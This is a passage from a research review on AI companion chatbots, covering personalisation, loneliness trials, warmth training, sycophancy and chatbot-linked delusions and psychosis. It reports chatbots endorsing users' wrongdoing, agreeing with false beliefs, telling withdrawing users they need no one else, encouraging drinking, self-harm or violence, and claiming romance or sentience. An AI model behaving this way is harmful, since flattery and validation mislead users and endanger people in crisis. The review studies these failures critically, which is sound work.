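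Personalisation did affect how much people disclosed. The number of personal details they revealed grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. People may therefore give more away to a chatbot with a memory without noticing. This finding needs to be replicated, because it came from one of many comparisons that the researchers had not planned in advance.

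Both personalised groups were initially less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive if it seems to know the user too early. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no memories to use, and it differed from the control group's only in its instructions to personalise replies. At least in this group, the wording of those instructions is a more likely cause than the chatbot seeming to know too much about the user.

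The most worrying result was that, after five days, the memory and control groups were less comfortable asking humans for advice. The profile group remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before, but the difference between the profile and control groups was statistically clear only for experts, such as therapists.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a ready-made profile feels like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so competes with human advisers. This does not explain why comfort with human advice also fell in the control group, whose chatbot had no memory. The trial also had no group that went without AI, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused the fall. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might have made other people seem less appealing as advisers.

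The trial probably gave personalisation less chance to create attachment than a companion app would. In a pilot, the chatbot had sometimes heightened the emotion in conversations, so the researchers instructed it not to. They also told the personalised versions to work in details about the user subtly instead of stating them outright. These instructions suit an adviser, but they remove much of the chatbot's apparent self and make its shared past with the user less obvious. The results are therefore a poor guide to what personalisation does in a companion that says it has missed the user.

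### Is agreement part of human-like talk?

Agreement is hard to classify as either personalisation or human-like talk. A sycophantic chatbot adapts to the user's opinions as they appear in the conversation, without needing a memory or profile.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested the effect of agreement on 1,000 people in the UK. Each person discussed a proposal on a subject such as higher taxes for the rich or animal testing with a GPT-5 chatbot for up to five minutes. The researchers randomly told the chatbot to argue for or against the proposal, and to behave as an extrovert or an introvert. They had already measured each person's opinion and personality.

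People rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but sharing their personality did not raise these ratings. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, perhaps because a conversation between two reserved partners is hard to keep going. In an analysis that included both kinds of match, the standardised effect on trust was 0.22 for opinion and −0.07 for personality.

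People misjudged how much the chatbot influenced them. They found it more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their opinions more when it disagreed. Some of that difference was probably inevitable, since a chatbot that agrees with someone has less to persuade them of.

Eder and colleagues did not measure attachment, and trust in a five-minute debating partner is very different from a bond with a companion. Their chatbot held a randomly chosen position, so it did not adapt to anyone. But their study suggests that some of the attachment Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking in the British trial may have come from agreement, because the steering vector that made Llama friendlier also made it more sycophantic. If so, a developer could reduce attachment somewhat by making a warm companion more willing to disagree. Testing this would require a trial that varies warmth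 and agreement separately.

### The combination that remains largely untested

Memory gives a chatbot more facts to mention, while fine-tuning on one user's preferences could teach it how much warmth, teasing or reassurance keeps that person happy. Someone put off by the friendliest setting in the British trial might get a cooler companion, while someone who loved it might get an even friendlier one. The trial's average results at each level of friendliness would then be a poor guide to how attached each of them could become.

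PRISM-X tested this kind of training with real people, but the conversations were short and it measured preferences instead of attachment. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could have different effects from the text they gave their chatbot. The same goes for personalisation based on emails or browsing history, or on guesses about the user, which their instructions ruled out.

De Freitas proposes a related experiment that would deepen users' attachment through personalisation, repeated contact or mutual self-disclosure, then test whether they find it harder to leave a companion that acts distressed when they say goodbye. De Freitas predicts that they will, because they would be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need them.

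A direct test of the combination would vary personalised fine-tuning and human-like dialogue independently, follow people for months and report whether each changes the effect of the other. It would also need a comparison group whose chatbot was trained on everyone's ratings. In PRISM-X, such training was enough to make models more relationship-seeking. Without this group, any extra attachment to a personalised chatbot could come mostly from the warmth that most raters reward, rather than from personalisation.

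## Do companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Several randomised experiments have shown that a conversation with a companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. Most trials that ran for weeks found no lasting relief on average. The evidence that companions make people lonelier comes mainly from studies in which users chose how much to chat, so it is unclear whether chatting made them lonelier or they chatted more because they were already lonely.

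Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they feel left out, isolated or short of companionship. Some researchers ask about the present moment and others about the past few weeks. A companion chatbot could easily change how someone feels right now without changing how lonely they are in general.

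### Relief after one conversation

For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to different 15-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot called Jessie, built on a version of GPT-3, and some talked to another participant. The researchers measured loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after the activity.

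| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation both in people who talked to an AI, knowing it was one, and in people who talked to another person. It also fell slightly in people who watched YouTube, but that drop could have been due to chance.

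The claim that a companion helps about as much as a stranger comes from this study, but its groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a confusing question about the survey, though the results held when these people were put back in. The human partner was a stranger doing a paid task, which makes for a less demanding comparison than a friend would.

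### The "feeling heard" explanation

The leading explanation for the relief is that companions make people feel heard, as if they are being listened to with attention, empathy and respect. De Freitas and colleagues tested this on 1,381 people with three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. One, called Jessie, had instructions to be caring and friendly. Another, a general assistant, could discuss any subject but had to stay formal and unemotional. The third could only help with grammar, unit conversion and simple arithmetic.

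Fifteen minutes with Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points. The formal assistant lowered it by 2.1 points, and the limited chatbot had no effect. People also felt far more heard by Jessie, averaging 70.6 out of 100 against 24.9 for the assistant. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Feeling heard accounted for about 6 of the 6.6 points that separated Jessie from the assistant. The chatbot's skill at managing the conversation, such as keeping track of context, accounted for less than half as much.

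The experiment is good evidence that a caring manner matters, but weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason. The researchers randomised the chatbot's manner, not how heard people felt, and someone who enjoyed the chat might report both feeling heard and feeling less lonely. The formal assistant was also colder than most real ones, displaying "Processing your request, please wait" while it composed each reply, so the 2.1 points probably understate the relief people get from confiding in ChatGPT.

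People who are asked about loneliness before a chat may also guess what answer the researchers hope for, so in a further experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. People who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Annoyance with the limited chatbot probably did not inflate this difference, since that chatbot had left loneliness unchanged in the earlier experiment.

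### Does the relief last?

In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who completed all seven days with Jessie, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that.

But the relief did not build up. Loneliness also fell in the control group, from an average of 37.1 on the second day to 33.1 on the fifth, perhaps because its 362 members found the daily questions themselves supportive. Jessie's users therefore seem to have started each chat no less lonely than people who had no companion. De Freitas, in the later review of attachment research, describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

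Three other trials ran longer. Li compared a chatbot with a fellow student in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*. Guingrich and Graziano compared a chatbot with word games in a trial described in De Freitas's review. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI.

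| Trial | Sample and length | What the researchers randomised | Result for loneliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 adults who finished, one week | Daily chats with a companion, or only a questionnaire | Lower after each chat, but no build-up over the week |
| Li | 296 first-semester students, two weeks | Texting a fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day | Fell only among those texting a fellow student |
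| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, 21 days | Daily chats with a companion, or word games | No overall difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Text or voice, and the type of conversation; everyone used a chatbot | Higher among people who chose to chat for longer |

Li's trial most directly challenges the idea that a companion chatbot can replace a stranger. Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a randomly chosen peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Li's team had designed the chatbot to be an ideal supportive friend and expected it to help about as much as the peer, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

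De Freitas objects that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. De Freitas also suggests that a peer may have helped by offering a way into a wider social circle. That is part of what human contact provides, so it hardly counts against the result, but it does mean that the result may not apply to people who are housebound or live in remote places, for whom a willing peer is harder to find. The journal is still a fair comparison for someone with nobody to text, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

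The two sets of findings are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt minutes after a chat, whereas Li looked for a change over two weeks. Regular chats can each make someone feel better for a short time without making them less lonely overall.

The review, which De Freitas co-wrote, describes a six-week trial that suggests companions may have a longer-lasting benefit. College students who had a companion app designed to improve wellbeing became less lonely than those who did not, and felt more connected to their university. But the comparison group received nothing, so the improvement might have come from having any regular activity devoted to their wellbeing. When Guingrich and Graziano gave their comparison group word games to play, they found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word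 games were also more habit-forming than the companion.

A month of friendly conversation likewise had no detectable effect on average wellbeing in Kirk and colleagues' British trial.

### Benefits that an average could hide

A few people could benefit a great deal even if the average effect is near zero. The best-known evidence, summarised by De Freitas, is a survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika. In answers to open-ended questions, 30 of them (3%) wrote that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The researchers had not asked about this specifically, so other students may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

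These accounts deserve to be taken seriously because people can often tell when a conversation has calmed them down. But the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how the students would have fared without Replika. It also covered only current users, missing anyone who had quit because the app made them feel worse.

App reviews show a similar pattern on a larger scale. De Freitas and colleagues used a language model to find mentions of loneliness in reviews of six chatbot apps. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave the app an average of 4.73 stars out of 5, compared with 3.96 from those who didn't. Many lonely users evidently value the app, though disappointed users may not have bothered to write a review.

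### Why users would be lonelier even if companions did nothing

Companions also attract people who are already lonely. About 90% of the students in Maples and colleagues' survey were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. If a study finds that companion users are lonelier than other people, their loneliness may have led them to the app rather than resulted from it, a problem called reverse causation.

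Suppose that 100 lonely people and 100 others can all use an app that has no effect on anyone. Forty of the lonely people and ten of the others use it. Then 40 of the 50 users are lonely (80%), compared with 60 of the 150 non-users (40%). A survey would find that users were twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, although the app hadn't made anyone lonelier.

Now suppose the app works, and 10 of the 40 lonely users stop being lonely. That leaves 30 lonely people among the 50 users, or 60%. Users would still be lonelier than non-users, so the app would look harmful in a survey even though it had helped people.

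The same problem affects comparisons between light and heavy users. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 3,201 conversations on Cleverbot, an older companion app, and found that those in which the user expressed loneliness averaged 34 minutes, compared with 18 for the rest. If lonely people chat for longer, heavy users will be lonelier even if the chatbot doesn't make them so. Gallup's finding that young people with AI friends are lonelier is ambiguous for the same reason.

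Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a chatbot by text or voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, so differences between those groups are good evidence of cause. For example, people assigned personal topics ended the trial slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones. But participants chose how long to chat each day. The best-known result, that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less, is therefore a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily causes harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

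The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of use left people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

### The purpose of use may matter more than the amount

Results from Character.AI users suggest that heavy use is not always a bad sign. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (not the team that catalogued Replika's harmful behaviour) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app. They measured wellbeing with six questions covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. They surveyed people only once and did not randomise anything.

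The 12% who said companionship was their main reason for using the app had lower wellbeing than other users, by 0.48 on the study's measure. The wellbeing gap between single people and those in relationships was almost the same, at 0.47. But more intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing, by 0.27 for each step up the intensity scale. That scale included how proud people felt about using chatbots, so cheerful people who liked chatbots may have scored highly on it. The positive link also disappeared when the researchers analysed the chat histories that 237 participants had donated.

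People who used the app both intensively and mainly for companionship seemed to fare worst. But this pattern appeared only when the researchers identified companionship use from users' stated main reason for using the app. They found no clear sign of it when they used people's descriptions of their chatbots or the donated chats instead. The evidence that heavy companionship use is especially harmful is therefore fairly fragile.

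Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from the app. If companions made up for missing human support, the link between a small social network and low wellbeing should be weaker among people who used them for company. The researchers found no meaningful difference. This is evidence against the idea that companions fill the gap, but it also gives no reason to think that using chatbots for company is worse for isolated people than for others. Stanford HAI's announcement of the research, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), therefore goes further than a one-off survey can support. As the researchers acknowledge, people with low wellbeing may be more likely to turn to chatbots for company.

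### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether a rise in chatbot use comes before or after a rise in loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They did not assign anyone to use a chatbot.

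The answer depended on how loneliness was measured. People who increased their social use of chatbots later scored as lonelier on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected later.

Both could be true, since chatbot use might make someone feel more isolated without changing how many people support them. But a single question is a noisier measure, and the result would be more convincing if it had appeared on both measures. In a preprint, Folk and Dunn urged caution because they were exploring the data for patterns rather than testing one specific prediction.

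The order of events does not show what caused the loneliness either. A failing relationship might lead someone to start talking to a chatbot in March, and the break-up might then leave them much lonelier by June.

### Do companions replace time with other people?

Companions could most plausibly deepen loneliness through displacement, where time with the chatbot replaces time with people. Some replacement clearly happens. De Freitas notes that a third of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey had chosen a companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation. But making that choice once need not reduce a person's human contact overall, and someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone loses no human contact by chatting with a companion.

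Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for displacement by surveying 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and contacting them again about a year later. Of these, 439 answered the second survey, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two links gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the association that runs through human contact:

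−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, which is a very small difference. The figures for using chatbots as companions and for confiding in them were about the same.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates do not support their conclusion that less in-person contact mainly explains heavier users' lower wellbeing. After they adjusted for in-person contact, the estimated association between intensive use and wellbeing was still −0.06, more than twice the size of the indirect effect through in-person contact. This remaining association was not statistically significant, but that does not show it was zero.

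Another weakness is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use and wellbeing. A user whose closest friends had moved away during the year would have less human contact, lower wellbeing and more reason to talk to a chatbot, even though the chatbot had not displaced anyone. Chatbot use a year earlier had no direct link with later wellbeing once the researchers allowed for earlier wellbeing and current use.

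Intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were more likely to drop out. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could not adjust for any differences they had not measured.

An experiment could better test whether companions displace human contact, but the existing ones give little help. Some people in the Google DeepMind trial became less comfortable asking humans for advice, but the trial had no comparison group that went without AI.

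### Are the most attached users the loneliest?

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found that the users with the strongest bonds to AI were the least lonely, which may be evidence against the idea that companions draw people away from human relationships. The study analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three quarters of them with general-purpose assistants. Latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar answers, produced five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as an object to those with an intimate bond.

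The intimate group was the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale, and the group that treated AI as an object was the loneliest, at 4.1. But the intimate group made up only 6.5% of the sample, or about 30 people, and group membership explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness.

The groups differed much more in how fully their need for closeness and care was met, with group membership explaining 34% of the variation. Sahandi and Banks take this to mean that AI can meet an immediate need for connection without resolving a person's wider isolation. But part of the 34% comes from the study's method, because the researchers defined the groups partly by how close people felt to the AI, then asked how talking to the AI affected their feelings of closeness.

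As with the Character.AI surveys, the causation could run in either direction. Chatbots might have made the intimate group less lonely, or people with satisfying social lives might bond more easily with anyone, including chatbots. Sahandi and Banks adjusted for weekly hours of use, which had no clear link with loneliness.

### What trials have not shown about heavy users

Trials of a few minutes a day reveal little about heavy users, but assigning people to use a companion for several hours a day would be hard to justify if researchers suspect it does harm. A more acceptable test would be to recruit existing heavy users and ask a random half to cut down.

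Zhao and colleagues reported that deactivating AI reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. This is a warning sign, but people use AI mostly for purposes other than company, so the result does not isolate the effect of companions. Giving up a companion could also be painful at first for someone attached to it, so a trial would have to last long enough to distinguish that distress from any later change in how much time the person spent with other people.

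## What can constant agreement do to judgement, and to a person in crisis?

A chatbot that takes the user's side can make people surer that they are right and less willing to apologise, even after one conversation. Randomised experiments on ordinary adults support this fairly well. Such agreement may be far more dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide. Running the same experiments on people in crisis would be unethical, so the evidence about them comes from chat logs, medical records, simulated users and lawsuits. It shows clearly that chatbots sometimes respond badly, but not how often this causes harm.

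### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is especially hard to spot in advice about other people, because the chatbot has only the user's account. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

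When people made ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate appears to have been 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the post's author to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the author in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

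These percentages cover only replies that clearly took a side, for both the ordinary requests and the harmful actions. A typical model clearly took a side in 885 replies to the 3,027 ordinary requests and in 1,432 replies to the 6,560 descriptions of harmful actions. Open endorsement is therefore rarer than the percentages suggest, although Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

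They then ran three experiments on how agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how those who got agreement differed from those who got criticism, on seven-point scales.

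| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, with a human-like or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. But people rated the agreeing replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains chatbots on user ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less likely to apologise.

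The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles real use. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from agreement making them less so. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and if a participant was right, an apology was not obviously the better outcome.

Neither a friendly, human-like tone nor the supposed source of the reply changed how much agreement affected people's judgement. This suggests that telling users they are talking to an AI will not protect them from flattery, and that agreement can distort judgement without human-like talk, at least in a brief exchange. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether agreement has more influence when it comes from a companion someone has confided in for months.

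### Does training for warmth make a chatbot agree more?

Tone may still matter, because it can change how often a chatbot agrees. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took replies from real conversations, rewrote them to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warmer models factual questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

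The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more mistakes, especially when the researchers added the kind of remark people make to a companion.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
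| The question, a mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase in errors, of 10 to 30 points. That range must describe particular models or conditions, because the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points.

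Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible for the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so they had not simply become less capable. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of the gap in errors.

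Companion apps often create a personality with a prompt instead of further training. In an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used a system prompt to tell two models to be warm. Accuracy fell, as it did after warmth training, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

These results fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that steering a model towards friendliness also made it more sycophantic. They do not show that a warm chatbot has to agree, because the researchers made the training replies warmer without specifically trying to teach the models to disagree kindly.

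### How comfort can turn into confirmation

An invented example shows how a series of kind replies can go wrong. A student tells her companion that she had a horrible day because her friends ate lunch without her. The companion replies that this sounds painful and that anyone would feel left out. This is a good reply because it accepts her feelings without accepting any particular explanation of what her friends did.

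Two nights later she writes that they planned it, and the companion answers that she deserves better friends. It has now accepted her explanation too. A human friend might have asked whether the others had finished class early.

The following week she says that the songs they post online contain hidden messages about her. The companion praises her for noticing things other people miss. When she mentions that her sister thinks she is imagining it, the companion says that it must be lonely not to be believed, and that *it* believes her. Her sister's doubt was her best chance of correcting the mistake, but the companion has treated it as another example of people letting her down.

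All four replies are warm and attentive, and the first would suit thousands of users having an ordinary bad day. But the companion keeps validating what she says after she has moved from describing a feeling to stating a false belief. A memory feature could make this worse if it stored "her friends planned to exclude her" as a fact and supplied it to every later conversation.

The same pattern can encourage withdrawal in someone who has no delusions. The student might say she would rather stay in and chat than go to her sister's birthday, and the companion might reply, "I love our evenings too." One such reply is harmless, but after a month of them, she has received affection every time she turned down an invitation. The companion could instead have sympathised with her tiredness and suggested going for an hour.

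Clinicians describe real cases that develop in a similar way. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. A safety test that scored each of the companion's replies without the earlier messages could easily rate most of the student's conversation as safe.

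### Testing Replika with simulated users

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model pose as nine Replika users to see how the companion responds over several turns. The model played a man and a woman with each of four conditions: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder. The ninth user was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships. A clinical psychologist selected the character descriptions, and a second model checked that each simulated user stayed in character.

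The researchers set Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Each simulated user first chatted about everyday matters, such as family and hobbies, then raised high-risk subjects. The study covered 25 scenarios and 1,674 exchanges. GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful, though combining the paper's separate rates for each type of user gives a figure closer to 14%.

| Scenario | Simulated user | Harmful replies |
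| --- | --- | --- |
| Making up for having eaten | Eating disorder | 62.5% |
| Using alcohol or drugs to cope | PTSD | 56.2% |
| Withdrawing from other people | Depression | 46.9% |
| Violent fantasy | Incel | 31.2% |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | Depression | 6.2% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | Depression | 0% |
| All four anxiety scenarios | Anxiety | 0% |

Replika responded much better to explicit talk of suicide than to withdrawal. When a depressed persona withdrew, it gave replies such as "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." One plausible reason is that a company can easily anticipate and filter suicidal statements, while someone giving up on their friends may just sound like a devoted user. Such replies are also close to what users want from an app that offers to be their partner.

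GPT-5 classed about 91% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring, and only 1.4% as refusing or setting a boundary. Supportive replies were usually harmless, but 71.8% were harmful when a simulated user said they intended to do something risky. One simulated user said they drank every night to manage flashbacks, and Replika promised to help them keep doing it.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Those for depression, PTSD and eating disorders seem to come from about 32 replies each, drawn from only two simulated users. GPT-5 agreed with the human coders on 86.8% of the replies they checked for harm, but a classifier that labelled every reply harmless would have scored about 85% if harmful replies were as rare in that sample as in the whole set. The single "harmful" label also covers failures of very different seriousness.

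The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke harmful replies, so the 15.2% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users get them. When they repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were harmful. The test is best read as evidence that both companions often kept being supportive when the user needed them to object.

### What do chat logs show about delusions?

A delusion is a fixed belief that someone keeps despite evidence against it. Journalists have popularised the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which people develop delusions, or existing ones worsen, during heavy chatbot use. It is not an established diagnosis, and the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that current evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

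*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed look at such conversations. The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. All 19 had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's, and their messages showed signs of delusion. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, so the evidence is largely about a general-purpose assistant, although every participant had expressed a bond with the chatbot.

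An AI model labelled the messages, agreeing with human coders 77.9% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% implied that the chatbot was sentient. Some delusions arose from the user's relationship with the chatbot. One user believed that OpenAI had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill the company's staff in revenge. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

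Romance and claims of sentience also tended to appear together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages. These are correlations. For example, a user who was already absorbed might both write more romantically and stay longer.

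The researchers manually checked every message that the AI model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One passage of the paper gives this figure as 17%, probably a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence.

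All 19 people had come to harm, so the logs cannot show how often such conversations end badly. Perhaps thousands of other users received equally flattering messages and came to no harm.

### Have newer models improved?

In a follow-up study, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and had newer models write the next reply at each point. The researchers scored each reply, then returned to the original conversation for the next one.

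| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claiming a relationship with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison. The researchers picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so even GPT-4o, which wrote most of them, looked much better on a second attempt. GPT-5.4's replies were still much better than that second attempt. Progress was uneven among other models, and the version of Grok 4.20 without step-by-step reasoning claimed a relationship with the user in 53.4% of its replies.

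Longer conversations were riskier. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is a particular problem for companions, because a long shared history is part of what they offer. Testing a product on a new account may therefore make it look safer than it is for its most attached users.

Replaying old conversations may also overstate the risk from a newer model. If the user had talked to that model from the start and it had questioned the delusion early, they might never have written the later messages that made the test so hard.

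### How common are these cases?

Medical records provide a rough lower limit. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 (0.013%) with psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and had rarely set off new ones.

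Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The clinicians link this to the model's well-known sycophancy, but by then far more people were using chatbots, and doctors had begun to ask about them.

Researchers in Denmark did a similar search of the records of nearly 54,000 (Fortune, 2026) psychiatric patients. They looked for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. The most common problem was worsening delusions, which affected 11 of them, according to PsyPost.

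Both searches must have missed cases, because they could only find those in which a doctor had learned about the chatbot and recorded it. They could also have counted people who would have become just as ill without a chatbot. A patient who already believes that strangers are sending them signals, for example, may start to find signals in a chatbot's replies too.

Individual case reports show how hard it is to separate the causes:

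- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had contributed to his psychosis.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over three months that she had supernatural powers. She had also had a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia before she reached hospital.
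- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. He had already received a diagnosis of psychosis, so the chatbot may have hindered his recovery but is unlikely to have started his illness.

### Who is more exposed?

The evidence is strongest for people with a psychotic illness, especially in its early stages. At Vanderbilt, 61% of patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people at this early stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Chatbots answer at any hour, but an agreeable one may give wrong answers. The groups were small and came from one hospital, and age may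 explain some of the difference, because younger patients are more likely both to be in a first episode and to use chatbots.

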